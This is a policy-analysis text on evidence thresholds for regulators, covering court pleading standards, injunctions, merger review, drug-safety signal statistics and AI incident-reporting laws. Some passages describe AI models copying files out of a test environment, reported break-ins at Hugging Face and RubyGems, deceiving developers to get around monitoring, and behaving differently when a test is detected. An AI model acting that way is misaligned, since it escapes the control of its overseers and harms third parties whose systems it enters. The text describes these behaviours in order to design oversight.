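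Hoffman, in *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure*, objected that this was not "no effect", because the same study found that claimants had become twice as likely to face a motion (the adjusted baseline estimate rose from 2.9% to 5.8%). If more motions are filed and the same share succeed, there are more dismissals. Multiplying the raw percentages in the table suggests that about 1.8% of cases in 2006 and 2.5% in 2010 lost at least part of a claim with no chance to amend. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from different samples and include the mortgage cases.

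Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery*, argued more generally that success rates cannot measure the effect of a new threshold, because the threshold changes people's behaviour. Defendants challenge claims they would previously have answered, some claimants never sue, and the parties settle different cases. Gelbach instead used the Federal Judicial Center's data to estimate the minimum share of claimants who lost discovery or a settlement because of the new threshold. Among cases that faced a motion after *Iqbal*, this minimum was 15.4% for employment discrimination, 18.1% for civil rights and 21.5% for most other claims.

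Those percentages are much smaller as a share of all litigation, because motions to dismiss are rare. Hubbard (2017), in *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*, put Gelbach's minimum at about 1% of all cases. Hubbard's own study used court records on more than 700,000 cases and a detailed sample of nearly 2,000. For claimants with lawyers, the rate of final dismissals held steady, and the rates of filing and settlement barely changed. Hubbard found some evidence of a much larger effect on people without lawyers, whom Cecil and colleagues had left out.

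Alexander Reinert, who had represented Iqbal in the Supreme Court, reached a less reassuring conclusion from more than 4,000 rulings in 15 courts. *Ruling Altered Civil Suits, to Detriment of Individuals* (Liptak, 2015) reports that the dismissal rate for individuals with lawyers rose from 42% before *Iqbal* to 59% afterwards, while the rate for companies went from 37% to 38%. Public Citizen's *Study shows Supreme Court's 2009 decision on pleading standards has significant impact* reports that the effects remained significant after Reinert controlled for several other possible explanations. Hubbard's results for claimants with lawyers are hard to reconcile with these findings, and the financial crisis changed the mix of cases at about the same time. Still, a higher threshold would be expected to do the most harm to people with the least access to information.

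These dismissal rates don't show whether courts dismissed the right claims. An earlier study by Reinert, summarised by Cecil and colleagues, looked at claims from the 1990s that trial judges had dismissed and appeals courts had revived. These claims later succeeded about as often as civil cases in general. This suggests that a complaint with little detail doesn't reliably indicate a weak case, although claims that win on appeal may be unusually strong.

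If the new test removed mainly weak claims, the surviving claims should succeed more often at later stages. Reinert found no such improvement. Gelbach (2016), in *Material Facts in the Debate Over Twombly and Iqbal*, examined nearly 2,000 employment and contract cases that had reached a summary judgment motion, and could not tell from the data whether the test's supporters or critics were right. The case for the higher threshold therefore rests on the money it saves, since nobody has shown that it removes mainly weak claims.

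The Supreme Court itself has applied the test leniently. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* counts only two cases since *Iqbal* in which the justices found the alleged facts insufficient. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), an appeals court had accepted an innocent explanation for a New York official's conduct and rejected the claim, but the justices unanimously revived it. The wording of a threshold may matter less than how generously officials read the evidence.

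### Restraining the defendant before trial

A claimant who expects serious harm before the trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restrains the defendant while the case continues. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because the sonar could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

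The appeals court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which Chief Justice Roberts called too lenient. He did not decide whether the groups were likely to win. He lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because he thought the public interest in realistic training plainly outweighed the harm the groups alleged.

Judge Richard Posner had put the underlying trade-off into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the injunction if:

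P × harm to the claimant without it > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant with it

P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. This rule restates the earlier one for false alarms and missed cases. If the claimant has a 30% chance of winning and would lose 9 units without the order, while the defendant would lose 1 unit with it, the comparison is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the court should grant the order. A court that follows *Winter* strictly might refuse, because a claimant with a 30% chance is not "likely" to win.

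Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that courts had long used a sliding scale, on which a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on another. Some appeals courts still accept "serious questions" about who will win when the hardships fall mainly on the claimant. For dangers that are severe but uncertain, the sliding scale makes more sense than a fixed minimum, provided the order is short and the claimant's estimate of the harm is credible.

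Federal courts also normally require the claimant to provide security, a sum that can compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. This gives the claimant a reason not to exaggerate. Federal agencies are exempt, so a company that an agency wrongly restrains usually bears its own losses.

### Two phases in UK merger review

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a similar sequence for mergers, but it can act without a lawsuit. In phase 1, which normally lasts up to 40 working days, it asks whether there is a realistic prospect that a merger will substantially reduce competition. The prospect must be more than fanciful but can be well below 50%. If the companies do not offer an acceptable remedy, the case can go to phase 2, which lasts about six months. The CMA can then ban the merger, but only if it finds that the harm is more likely than not.

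The CMA can order the companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates. It needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a merger is under way or has already happened, and does not yet need evidence of harm to competition. The order ensures that the CMA can still either approve or block the deal, since a merger is hard to undo once the companies have combined their staff and systems.

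Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard shows how the second phase can narrow a case. In September 2022 the CMA found a realistic prospect of harm in both console gaming and cloud gaming, where players stream games from remote servers. New evidence in phase 2 indicated that Microsoft would lose money by withholding Activision's most popular game from a rival console, so the CMA dropped its concern about console gaming. It blocked the deal in April 2023 over cloud gaming alone, and approved a restructured version that October.

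The CMA clears most of the mergers it reviews in phase 1, so the low threshold does not send every deal to a long investigation. But the threshold does give the CMA leverage, because companies may offer concessions in phase 1 to avoid the delay of phase 2, much as defendants settle to avoid discovery. Some of those concessions will address harm that would never have occurred.

### What carries over to AI regulators

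Courts depend on a claimant who has suffered harm or is likely to suffer it. In the example of the copied files, nobody has been harmed, and the people most at risk may not know that the log exists. A regulator with the necessary legal powers can still ask about it, as the CMA does with mergers that have not yet harmed customers.

Souter's argument about cost applies to a regulator only when it asks for a great deal. A demand for seven years of internal messages would be as burdensome as the search in *Twombly* and should need facts that make a specific problem plausible. A request for one log and a written explanation can rest on much less, because it is cheap and, as Kaplow's argument requires, the developer normally holds the evidence. If the developer's answer leaves the main question open, the regulator can ask for the next most informative record. Its engineers are also in a better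 position than a judge to tell which records those are, provided that it employs people who understand the systems. (Lawsuits against AI companies, and European rules on disclosing evidence in them, belong with the later discussion of fines and liability.)

A process without a claimant also lacks some useful checks. People who sue spend their own money, which discourages some weak claims, and they can appeal if a judge dismisses a good one. An employee or researcher who sends an alert to a regulator usually pays nothing and may never learn why the regulator dropped it. The regulator therefore needs its own screening, and it should record its reasons for closing an alert so that someone else can review them.

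If the regulator later changes its investigation threshold, it will also face Gelbach's problem. If a larger share of inquiries then confirm a danger, the screening may have improved, or people may have stopped reporting the cases that are hardest to prove. To tell the difference, the regulator could fully investigate a small random sample of the alerts it would otherwise have dropped.

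## How drug regulators move from a signal to a withdrawal

Drug regulators don't need a claimant either, and they start from weaker evidence than a court would accept. Anyone can report that a patient took a medicine and then fell ill, without having to establish whether the medicine caused the illness.

Regulators rely on these reports because clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every danger. Of the 222 new treatments the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% were later withdrawn for safety reasons, received the agency's most prominent warning or prompted a public safety notice, according to an FDA presentation.

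### Who decides at each stage

In drug safety, a signal is information suggesting a possible new causal link that deserves checking. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators look for signals, and an expert committee called PRAC assesses them.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Who decides in the EU | Who decides in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual report | Someone's suspicion | The patient, doctor or company | The same |
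| Signal | More reports than expected, or one striking case | EMA or national staff | FDA staff |
| Validation | Enough to justify a full assessment | EMA or national staff, then a lead assessor | One FDA staff member, often after consulting others |
| Assessment | Everything available on whether the drug is the cause | PRAC | A team of FDA specialists |
| Action | Depends on the action | The European Commission or national regulators | The FDA official responsible for the drug |

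FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) sets out the American procedure. In the first phase, which should take about 45 days, staff make rough counts of reports and search the literature, and they may ask the company for information. They normally leave new inspections, product tests and a full review of the reports until the second phase. That phase should take at most six months if the possible risk could affect public health or the balance of the drug's benefits and risks, and 12 months otherwise. A signal counts as an emergency if people have died, many more could be affected and quick action could save lives. In that case, senior officials set the timetable.

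The second phase ends with one of three findings. The risk is "identified" if there is adequate evidence of a link with the drug, "refuted" if there is adequate evidence that a link is unlikely, and "indeterminate" if the evidence is inconclusive. Officials can act on an indeterminate risk as well as an identified one.

### What each action requires

Changing the label is the FDA's main tool. By law the FDA can add a warning when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", but *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that how much evidence this requires is open to interpretation. It cites a review of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, about two thirds of which relied on individual case reports. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* says that the FDA does not document how its panels weigh the evidence for a label change. Under an FDA procedure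 from 2019, the company has 30 days to submit the new wording or a rebuttal.

A signal of a serious risk can be enough for the FDA to require the company to run a new study. It can also restrict how doctors prescribe a drug or how pharmacies supply it. The FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) describes requests to withdraw a product as rare.

If a company refuses to withdraw a drug, the FDA must offer it a hearing before revoking approval. One legal ground is that new clinical evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe". This wording favours the regulator because the company must still be able to show that the drug is safe, as it had to before selling it. In an emergency, the US health secretary can suspend approval and hold the hearing afterwards, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

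### How many signals lead to action

EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines on the market in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About two thirds came from screening the database, and most of the others from scientific literature.

| Result of EMA's review | Potential signals | Share |
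|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74% |
| Review still open | 175 | 15% |
| Monitored | 99 | 8% |
| Passed to PRAC and assessed | 33 | 3% |

National regulators validated another 27 signals, so PRAC assessed 60 in total. By the end of the year, 26 had led to new product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring and 21 were still open. The remaining one led to a referral, a formal review that can end in a restriction or withdrawal.

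That signal concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The EU temporarily stopped the vaccine's use in people aged 65 and over, then lifted the restriction in July 2025. The FDA suspended its US licence the following month. Even when regulators know that a product probably causes harm, they still have to judge whether its benefits are worth the risk.

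Dhodapkar and colleagues at Yale examined 603 potential signals that the FDA reported between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and 78% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action (HealthDay, 2022).

The American count, however, starts later in the process, with signals that FDA staff had already judged worth publishing. Of the European signals that PRAC assessed, excluding those still open, 27 of 39 (69%) led to action. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), which examined an earlier point in the American process, found that FDA drug staff closed most new signals in the first phase. In both systems, screening removes most false alarms before anyone considers a severe measure.

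When regulators publish signals early, readers may mistake them for findings. Of the 20 entries on the FDA's list for January to March 2026, the agency had closed two without action by 4 June and was still evaluating the other 18. In *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the FDA stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug carries the risk, and tells patients with questions to speak to their doctor.

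### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can spot every pattern by reading 1.8 million reports, so regulators use statistics to decide which patterns to examine. The basic measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs.

Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Mention the event | Do not mention it | Total |
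|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 59,700 | 60,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The ratio here is (12 / 400) / (300 / 60,000), or 3% divided by 0.5%, which is 6. The event's share of reports is six times as large for this drug as for the others.

A second measure, chi-squared, tests whether a gap that large could easily be chance. With N as the total number of reports, and with Yates's correction, which makes the test more cautious when counts are small, the formula is:

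χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For these figures:

χ² = 60,400 × (600,000 − 30,200)² / (400 × 60,000 × 312 × 60,088) ≈ 44

In 2001 the statistician Stephen Evans and two colleagues at the UK medicines regulator proposed flagging any drug-event combination with at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. The example easily passes all three tests. These thresholds are low, suited to deciding what a specialist should read next. When a drug and an event have no real link, chance alone gives a chi-squared of 4 or more nearly 5% of the time (counting shortfalls as well as excesses), and a large database contains a huge number of combinations.

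### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

A single report can produce a very high ratio of observed to expected reports. If the expected number of reports of an event, based on the database, is 0.05 and one arrives, the ratio is 20.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that most drugs and events are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses the information component:

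IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 to both numbers changes the ratio much more when there are few reports than when there are many. The single report's ratio falls from 20 to about 2.7. In the earlier example of 12 reports, the expected number is 400 × 312 / 60,400, or about 2.1, and the ratio falls only from 5.8 to 4.9. The centre also calculates a range of uncertainty and flags a combination only if the lower end is above zero. The lower end is about 1.3 for the 12 reports and about −2.3 for the single one.

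The FDA uses a related score called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). In an example from the FDA's white paper on data mining, a single report with a raw ratio of 10,000 scores close to 1, which means no signal. With four reports, a high score is much easier to reach.

Shrinkage prevents many false alarms but can delay the discovery of a rare, real reaction, so specialists don't rely on the scores alone. The FDA's older *Guidance for Industry* accepts that one well-documented case can be a signal, particularly if the event hardly ever happens without the drug or if it returned when the patient took the drug again (a "positive rechallenge").

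### How well the methods work

When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying diseases and 17% needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions suggests that the method picks up real effects, but it doesn't show how many real effects the method missed.

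Lindquist and colleagues tested an early version of the Uppsala method in 2000 by checking its results against the known reactions listed in standard reference books. The books listed 44% of the drug-reaction combinations that the method flagged and about 15% of those it did not. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been reactions that the books had not yet recorded, so these figures do not give an exact error rate.

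The speed of detection matters too. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that the PRR first flagged severe muscle breakdown with the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin five to seven months after its US launch. The label had listed that reaction from the start. In another retrospective test, the FDA found that data mining could have detected faulty wires in an implanted heart defibrillator in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did. Retrospective tests probably overstate how well the software performs, because the researchers already know which signal to look for.

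### Why a signal is not proof

Most side effects never reach a database. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies put the median rate of under-reporting at 94%. If doctors report one drug's side effects more readily than another's, the number of reports may differ even when the two drugs cause side effects equally often.

The database also doesn't contain the number of people who took each drug. In the worked example, the 12 cases could have occurred among 1,000 patients or 10 million. A PRR of 6 therefore doesn't mean patients taking the drug are six times as likely to suffer the event. The ratio can even rise when reports of the drug's other side effects fall.

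Publicity can distort the figures further. The FDA cites the blood thinner Pradaxa as a drug whose statistical association with serious bleeding raised questions about cause. Doctors reported many cases after its launch in 2010, partly because the drug was new and in the news. When the FDA compared insurance and medical records, it found bleeding was no more common among new users of Pradaxa than among new users of warfarin, the older treatment, whose bleeding risk was so familiar that few doctors reported it.

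Further evidence can also strengthen a signal. After the software flagged liver damage among users of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement, investigators read the patients' clinical records. The damage had appeared at plausible intervals after patients took the supplement, and in most cases the investigators could find no other cause. The records added so much to the original reports because they were a different kind of evidence. The manufacturer recalled the product in 2009.

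### The 2021 pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use in February 2021. By mid-April, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, and the reporting system for vaccines contained six cases of women aged 18 to 48 with blood clots in the veins that drain the brain. All six also had low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, and one had died. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the vaccine while they investigated.

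Six cases is a small number. Clots of this kind affect roughly 2 to 16 people per million each year, so chance alone might produce one to four cases among 6.8 million people in two weeks. Officials were worried because the clots occurred together with low platelets, which is extremely unusual. Only a week earlier, European regulators had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The condition was also dangerous to treat, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make it worse.

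The publicity and a search for further cases raised the total to 15, among about 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women, 13 were under 50, and three had died. The rate among women under 50 was about 7 per million doses. CDC analysts estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would prevent roughly 600 to 1,400 Covid deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. The CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume, with one abstention. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, ten days after it began, and added a warning about the clots.

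In December 2021 the CDC's advisers recommended other vaccines over this one. By the following spring there were 60 confirmed cases, nine of them fatal. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not get or would not accept another. It revoked the authorisation in June 2023 at the manufacturer's request, after demand had collapsed and the last American doses had expired.

Critics said the pause damaged confidence in vaccination while Covid was killing about 700 Americans a day. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll taken during the pause, fewer than half of adults considered the vaccine safe, compared with more than 70% for each of its two main rivals. Only 22% of unvaccinated adults said they were willing to take it.

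Officials replied that doctors urgently needed to learn how to recognise and treat the condition, and that people would trust the vaccines more if they saw regulators take a danger seriously. They added that this vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses Americans had received, so most people could have a different one. The poll can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the clots themselves, which would have made the news even without a pause. Daily vaccinations were also about to fall anyway, because the people keenest to be vaccinated already had been.

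The pause seems defensible on balance. Substitutes were available, so ten days without this vaccine did relatively little harm, and the search more than doubled the number of known cases. But an urgent warning to doctors could have achieved part of this without a pause. The episode also shows that temporary restrictions are not always fully reversible, because the agencies could not restore the vaccine's reputation even though they could lift the pause in a day.

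### Adverse event reporting for AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose a similar reporting system for AI. Drawing on US systems for medicines, transport and cybersecurity, they recommend that developers should at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, while users and other companies could report lesser ones voluntarily. They favour legal protection for those who report promptly and honestly, which should also make developers less reluctant to monitor their models. (The reporting duties that lawmakers have actually adopted come in the next section.)

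The proposal is convincing as a way for regulators to learn what goes wrong. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can tell little about the size of a risk from reports unless they know how often people use a model, and that reporters must be able to recognise an event. The statistical methods also have problems that are much less serious for drugs.

One problem with applying the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to AI is that it compares one drug with thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The PRR can identify a model that is worse than its competitors, but not a fault they all share. If reports about every company's models mention copied files equally often, each model has a PRR of 1, however dangerous the behaviour is.

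Frequent updates also make signals harder to detect. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, while a developer may change a model several times a year. If the 12 reports in the worked example were split evenly across six successive versions of a model, each version would have only two reports, below the minimum of three cases. Combining the reports would meet the minimum but could hide a fault that began with the latest version.

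The calculation also depends on everyone giving the same event the same name. Drug regulators use a standard medical dictionary and can group related terms, as the FDA did for different descriptions of severe liver injury. One engineer might call the copied files a data leak, another an escape from a test environment and a third a software bug. An AI regulator would need agreed categories before its counts meant much, and it should keep the original descriptions so it can re-sort them when the categories change.

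For a harm that has never occurred with any product, a and c are both zero, so the PRR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The earlier base-rate figures showed that a lack of real cases is only mildly reassuring. Waiting for a cluster of cases is tolerable when each case injures one patient, but it would be a poor policy for an AI system whose first serious failure could injure thousands.

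Drug regulators don't always wait for a reported case of harm. The FDA counts unresolved concerns from laboratory and animal studies as potential risks, along with reactions it would expect from a drug's properties or has seen in similar drugs. The equivalents for AI are worrying test results, near misses and failures in similar models, each of which could justify an inquiry before anyone has been harmed.

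AI regulators could also have two advantages over drug regulators. Developers often know how many people use a model and for what, so they can supply the usage figures that drug databases lack. Engineers can also give a model the same task hundreds of times in a sealed environment, provided they have kept the exact version and its settings, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again may be dangerous. If the copying recurs, they have something close to a positive rechallenge from a single report. If it doesn't, the negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

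AI regulators are in a weaker legal position than drug regulators. A drug company must produce evidence of safety before it can sell a drug, and loses its approval if the evidence no longer shows that the drug is safe. Frontier AI developers need no comparable approval in the United States or the EU. A regulator that receives an alarming report about a model may therefore have no earlier trials to compare it with, and will often have to get the basic safety evidence from the developer during the inquiry.

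## Which AI incidents must be reported, and what a report sets off

Regulators often learn of an incident only if the developer reports it, so reporting comes before every other step. It is also the least burdensome step, so it should require the least evidence.

Lawmakers still have to set a threshold by deciding which events count, how sure the developer must be, and when the reporting deadline starts to run. Suppose an engineer notices the log of copied files on a Monday. By Wednesday a colleague suspects that the model has broken out of its test environment, and five weeks later the company confirms it. If the law requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident, the company could plausibly count from any of those dates.

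Defining a reportable incident can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

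The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the job went to NASA, which has no power over them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. NASA's analysts read each one, remove identifying details, and send back a dated slip as proof that the person reported.

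The slip is valuable because it gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or signs of incompetence. A separate federal rule stops the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents.

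A person needs almost no evidence to use this channel, since they only have to think that something unsafe happened. Aircraft operators have a separate duty to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

NASA has received more than two million reports. Like reports of drug side effects, they cannot show how common a problem is. The immunity skews them further, because pilots have the strongest reason to report a mistake when they suspect that the FAA saw it.

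Some of this would be hard to copy for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but readers could often identify the developer of an unusual frontier model from a description of the model. It would be easier to separate the people who collect reports from those who impose penalties, and to grant limited immunity for prompt reports.

### How the frontier AI rules compare

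As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates from 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July and was referred to two committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, then pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

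| Rule | Reportable even if nobody is harmed | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Disputed (see below) | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Some deception of the developer by a model | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
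| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from January 2027) | Essentially as in California | In New York, facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Theft of a model, loss of control, some deception | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
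| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Attempts to evade oversight, dangerous capabilities, near misses | The developer knows or reasonably believes | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law limits to events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

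Few events meet this definition, which New York and Illinois largely share. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it so far. Californian officials took the same view of OpenAI's models breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same list but drops the injury condition for access to weights and loss of control, so three of its four triggers require no harm. It does not define "loss of control", so regulators or courts would have to decide whether an escape from a test environment is enough. The bill would displace the three state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

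The rules also differ in how they treat a developer that is unsure whether an incident has occurred. In California's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, which favours a company that investigates slowly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. The AI Incident Reporting Act depends on what the developer actually knows or believes, so a company could argue that nobody there had yet formed the belief. The FRONTIER Act's wording is the best of the three because it gives a developer no reason to avoid reaching a conclusion.

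In California, and under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if a developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That report goes to the police or another suitable authority, because reporting to a regulator would be of little use in an emergency.

In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights within 15. They must report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between their model and the event, even without proof. They must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.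 A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because it can spread while the developer is still working out what happened.

Whether a developer must report the unexplained log of copied files depends on which rule applies. California would probably not require a report, because nobody has been hurt and nothing yet indicates deception. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would depend on whether the files included the model's weights and on what "loss of control" means. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to obtain unauthorised access to systems, so a developer who reasonably believed such behaviour had occurred would have a week to report it.

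### The EU definition of a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". Whether they must report a particular event depends on the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) sets out. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
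- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at another company's servers must be reported only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If they are right, the duty to report depends partly on luck, because the same model failure may or may not cause a listed harm.

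Fischer and Presta doubt that even the Hugging Face incident, which caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, counts as a serious incident. They note that the European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but are not binding. The Code of Practice has the same weakness, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting breaches, which the Act itself does not list.

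The uncertainty has already affected what the AI Office receives. OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report on a later one, "RubyGems", as the Commission confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office still learned of the second incident and contacted the company.

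Lawmakers could fix this by expanding the definition to include a model's unauthorised access to other people's systems. A developer can observe such access directly but may have no way of knowing whether it later harmed someone.

### What an employee must believe

An employee may learn of an incident that the company has decided not to report. The evidence the employee needs to be legally protected for reporting it is a separate threshold, because a law that protected only those who turned out to be right would protect hardly anyone when a warning is most useful.

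SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to make a report.

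An employee can be protected without being very certain, but only if the danger they believe in is extreme. An engineer who finds the copied files alarming but cannot say what catastrophe they might lead to could therefore not be protected.

If a developer punishes an employee who made a protected report, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. It is sensible to put the heavier burden on the developer because it knows its own reasons and holds the personnel records.

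Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers, including contractors and former staff, who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. A reasonable suspicion of a possible breach is enough to qualify for protection. If the employer later harms the worker's position, the harm is presumed to be retaliation.

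CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments and finds whistleblower protections in most of them, but not in New York's RAISE Act. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention any such protections either. That bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, so an employee could do so too, but would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired.

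### From crash report to recall

Automated driving provides an example of a complete route from first report to corrective action for AI products already in use. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to report these crashes even if they did not think the system was at fault. An unconfirmed allegation in a news story or lawsuit was enough to start the reporting period, which was one day for the most serious crashes until NHTSA extended it to five in June 2025.

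NHTSA staff screen these reports along with complaints from drivers. If they see a possible defect, they open a preliminary evaluation and require the manufacturer to answer questions. If the concern remains, they move to an engineering analysis, in which they gather more data and run their own tests. They can then ask for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses can argue its case at a public meeting and then in court, where the government has to prove the defect. A US appeals court held in 1975 that this normally means showing a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. Most cases never get that far, because the manufacturer recalls the product voluntarily.

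The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver, went through both stages and led to a voluntary recall.

| Date | Step | Main evidence at the time | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Preliminary evaluation | 11 crashes at emergency scenes since 2018, with 17 injuries and one death | about 765,000 |
| June 2022 | Engineering analysis | 16 such crashes, and a review of 106 others | about 830,000 |
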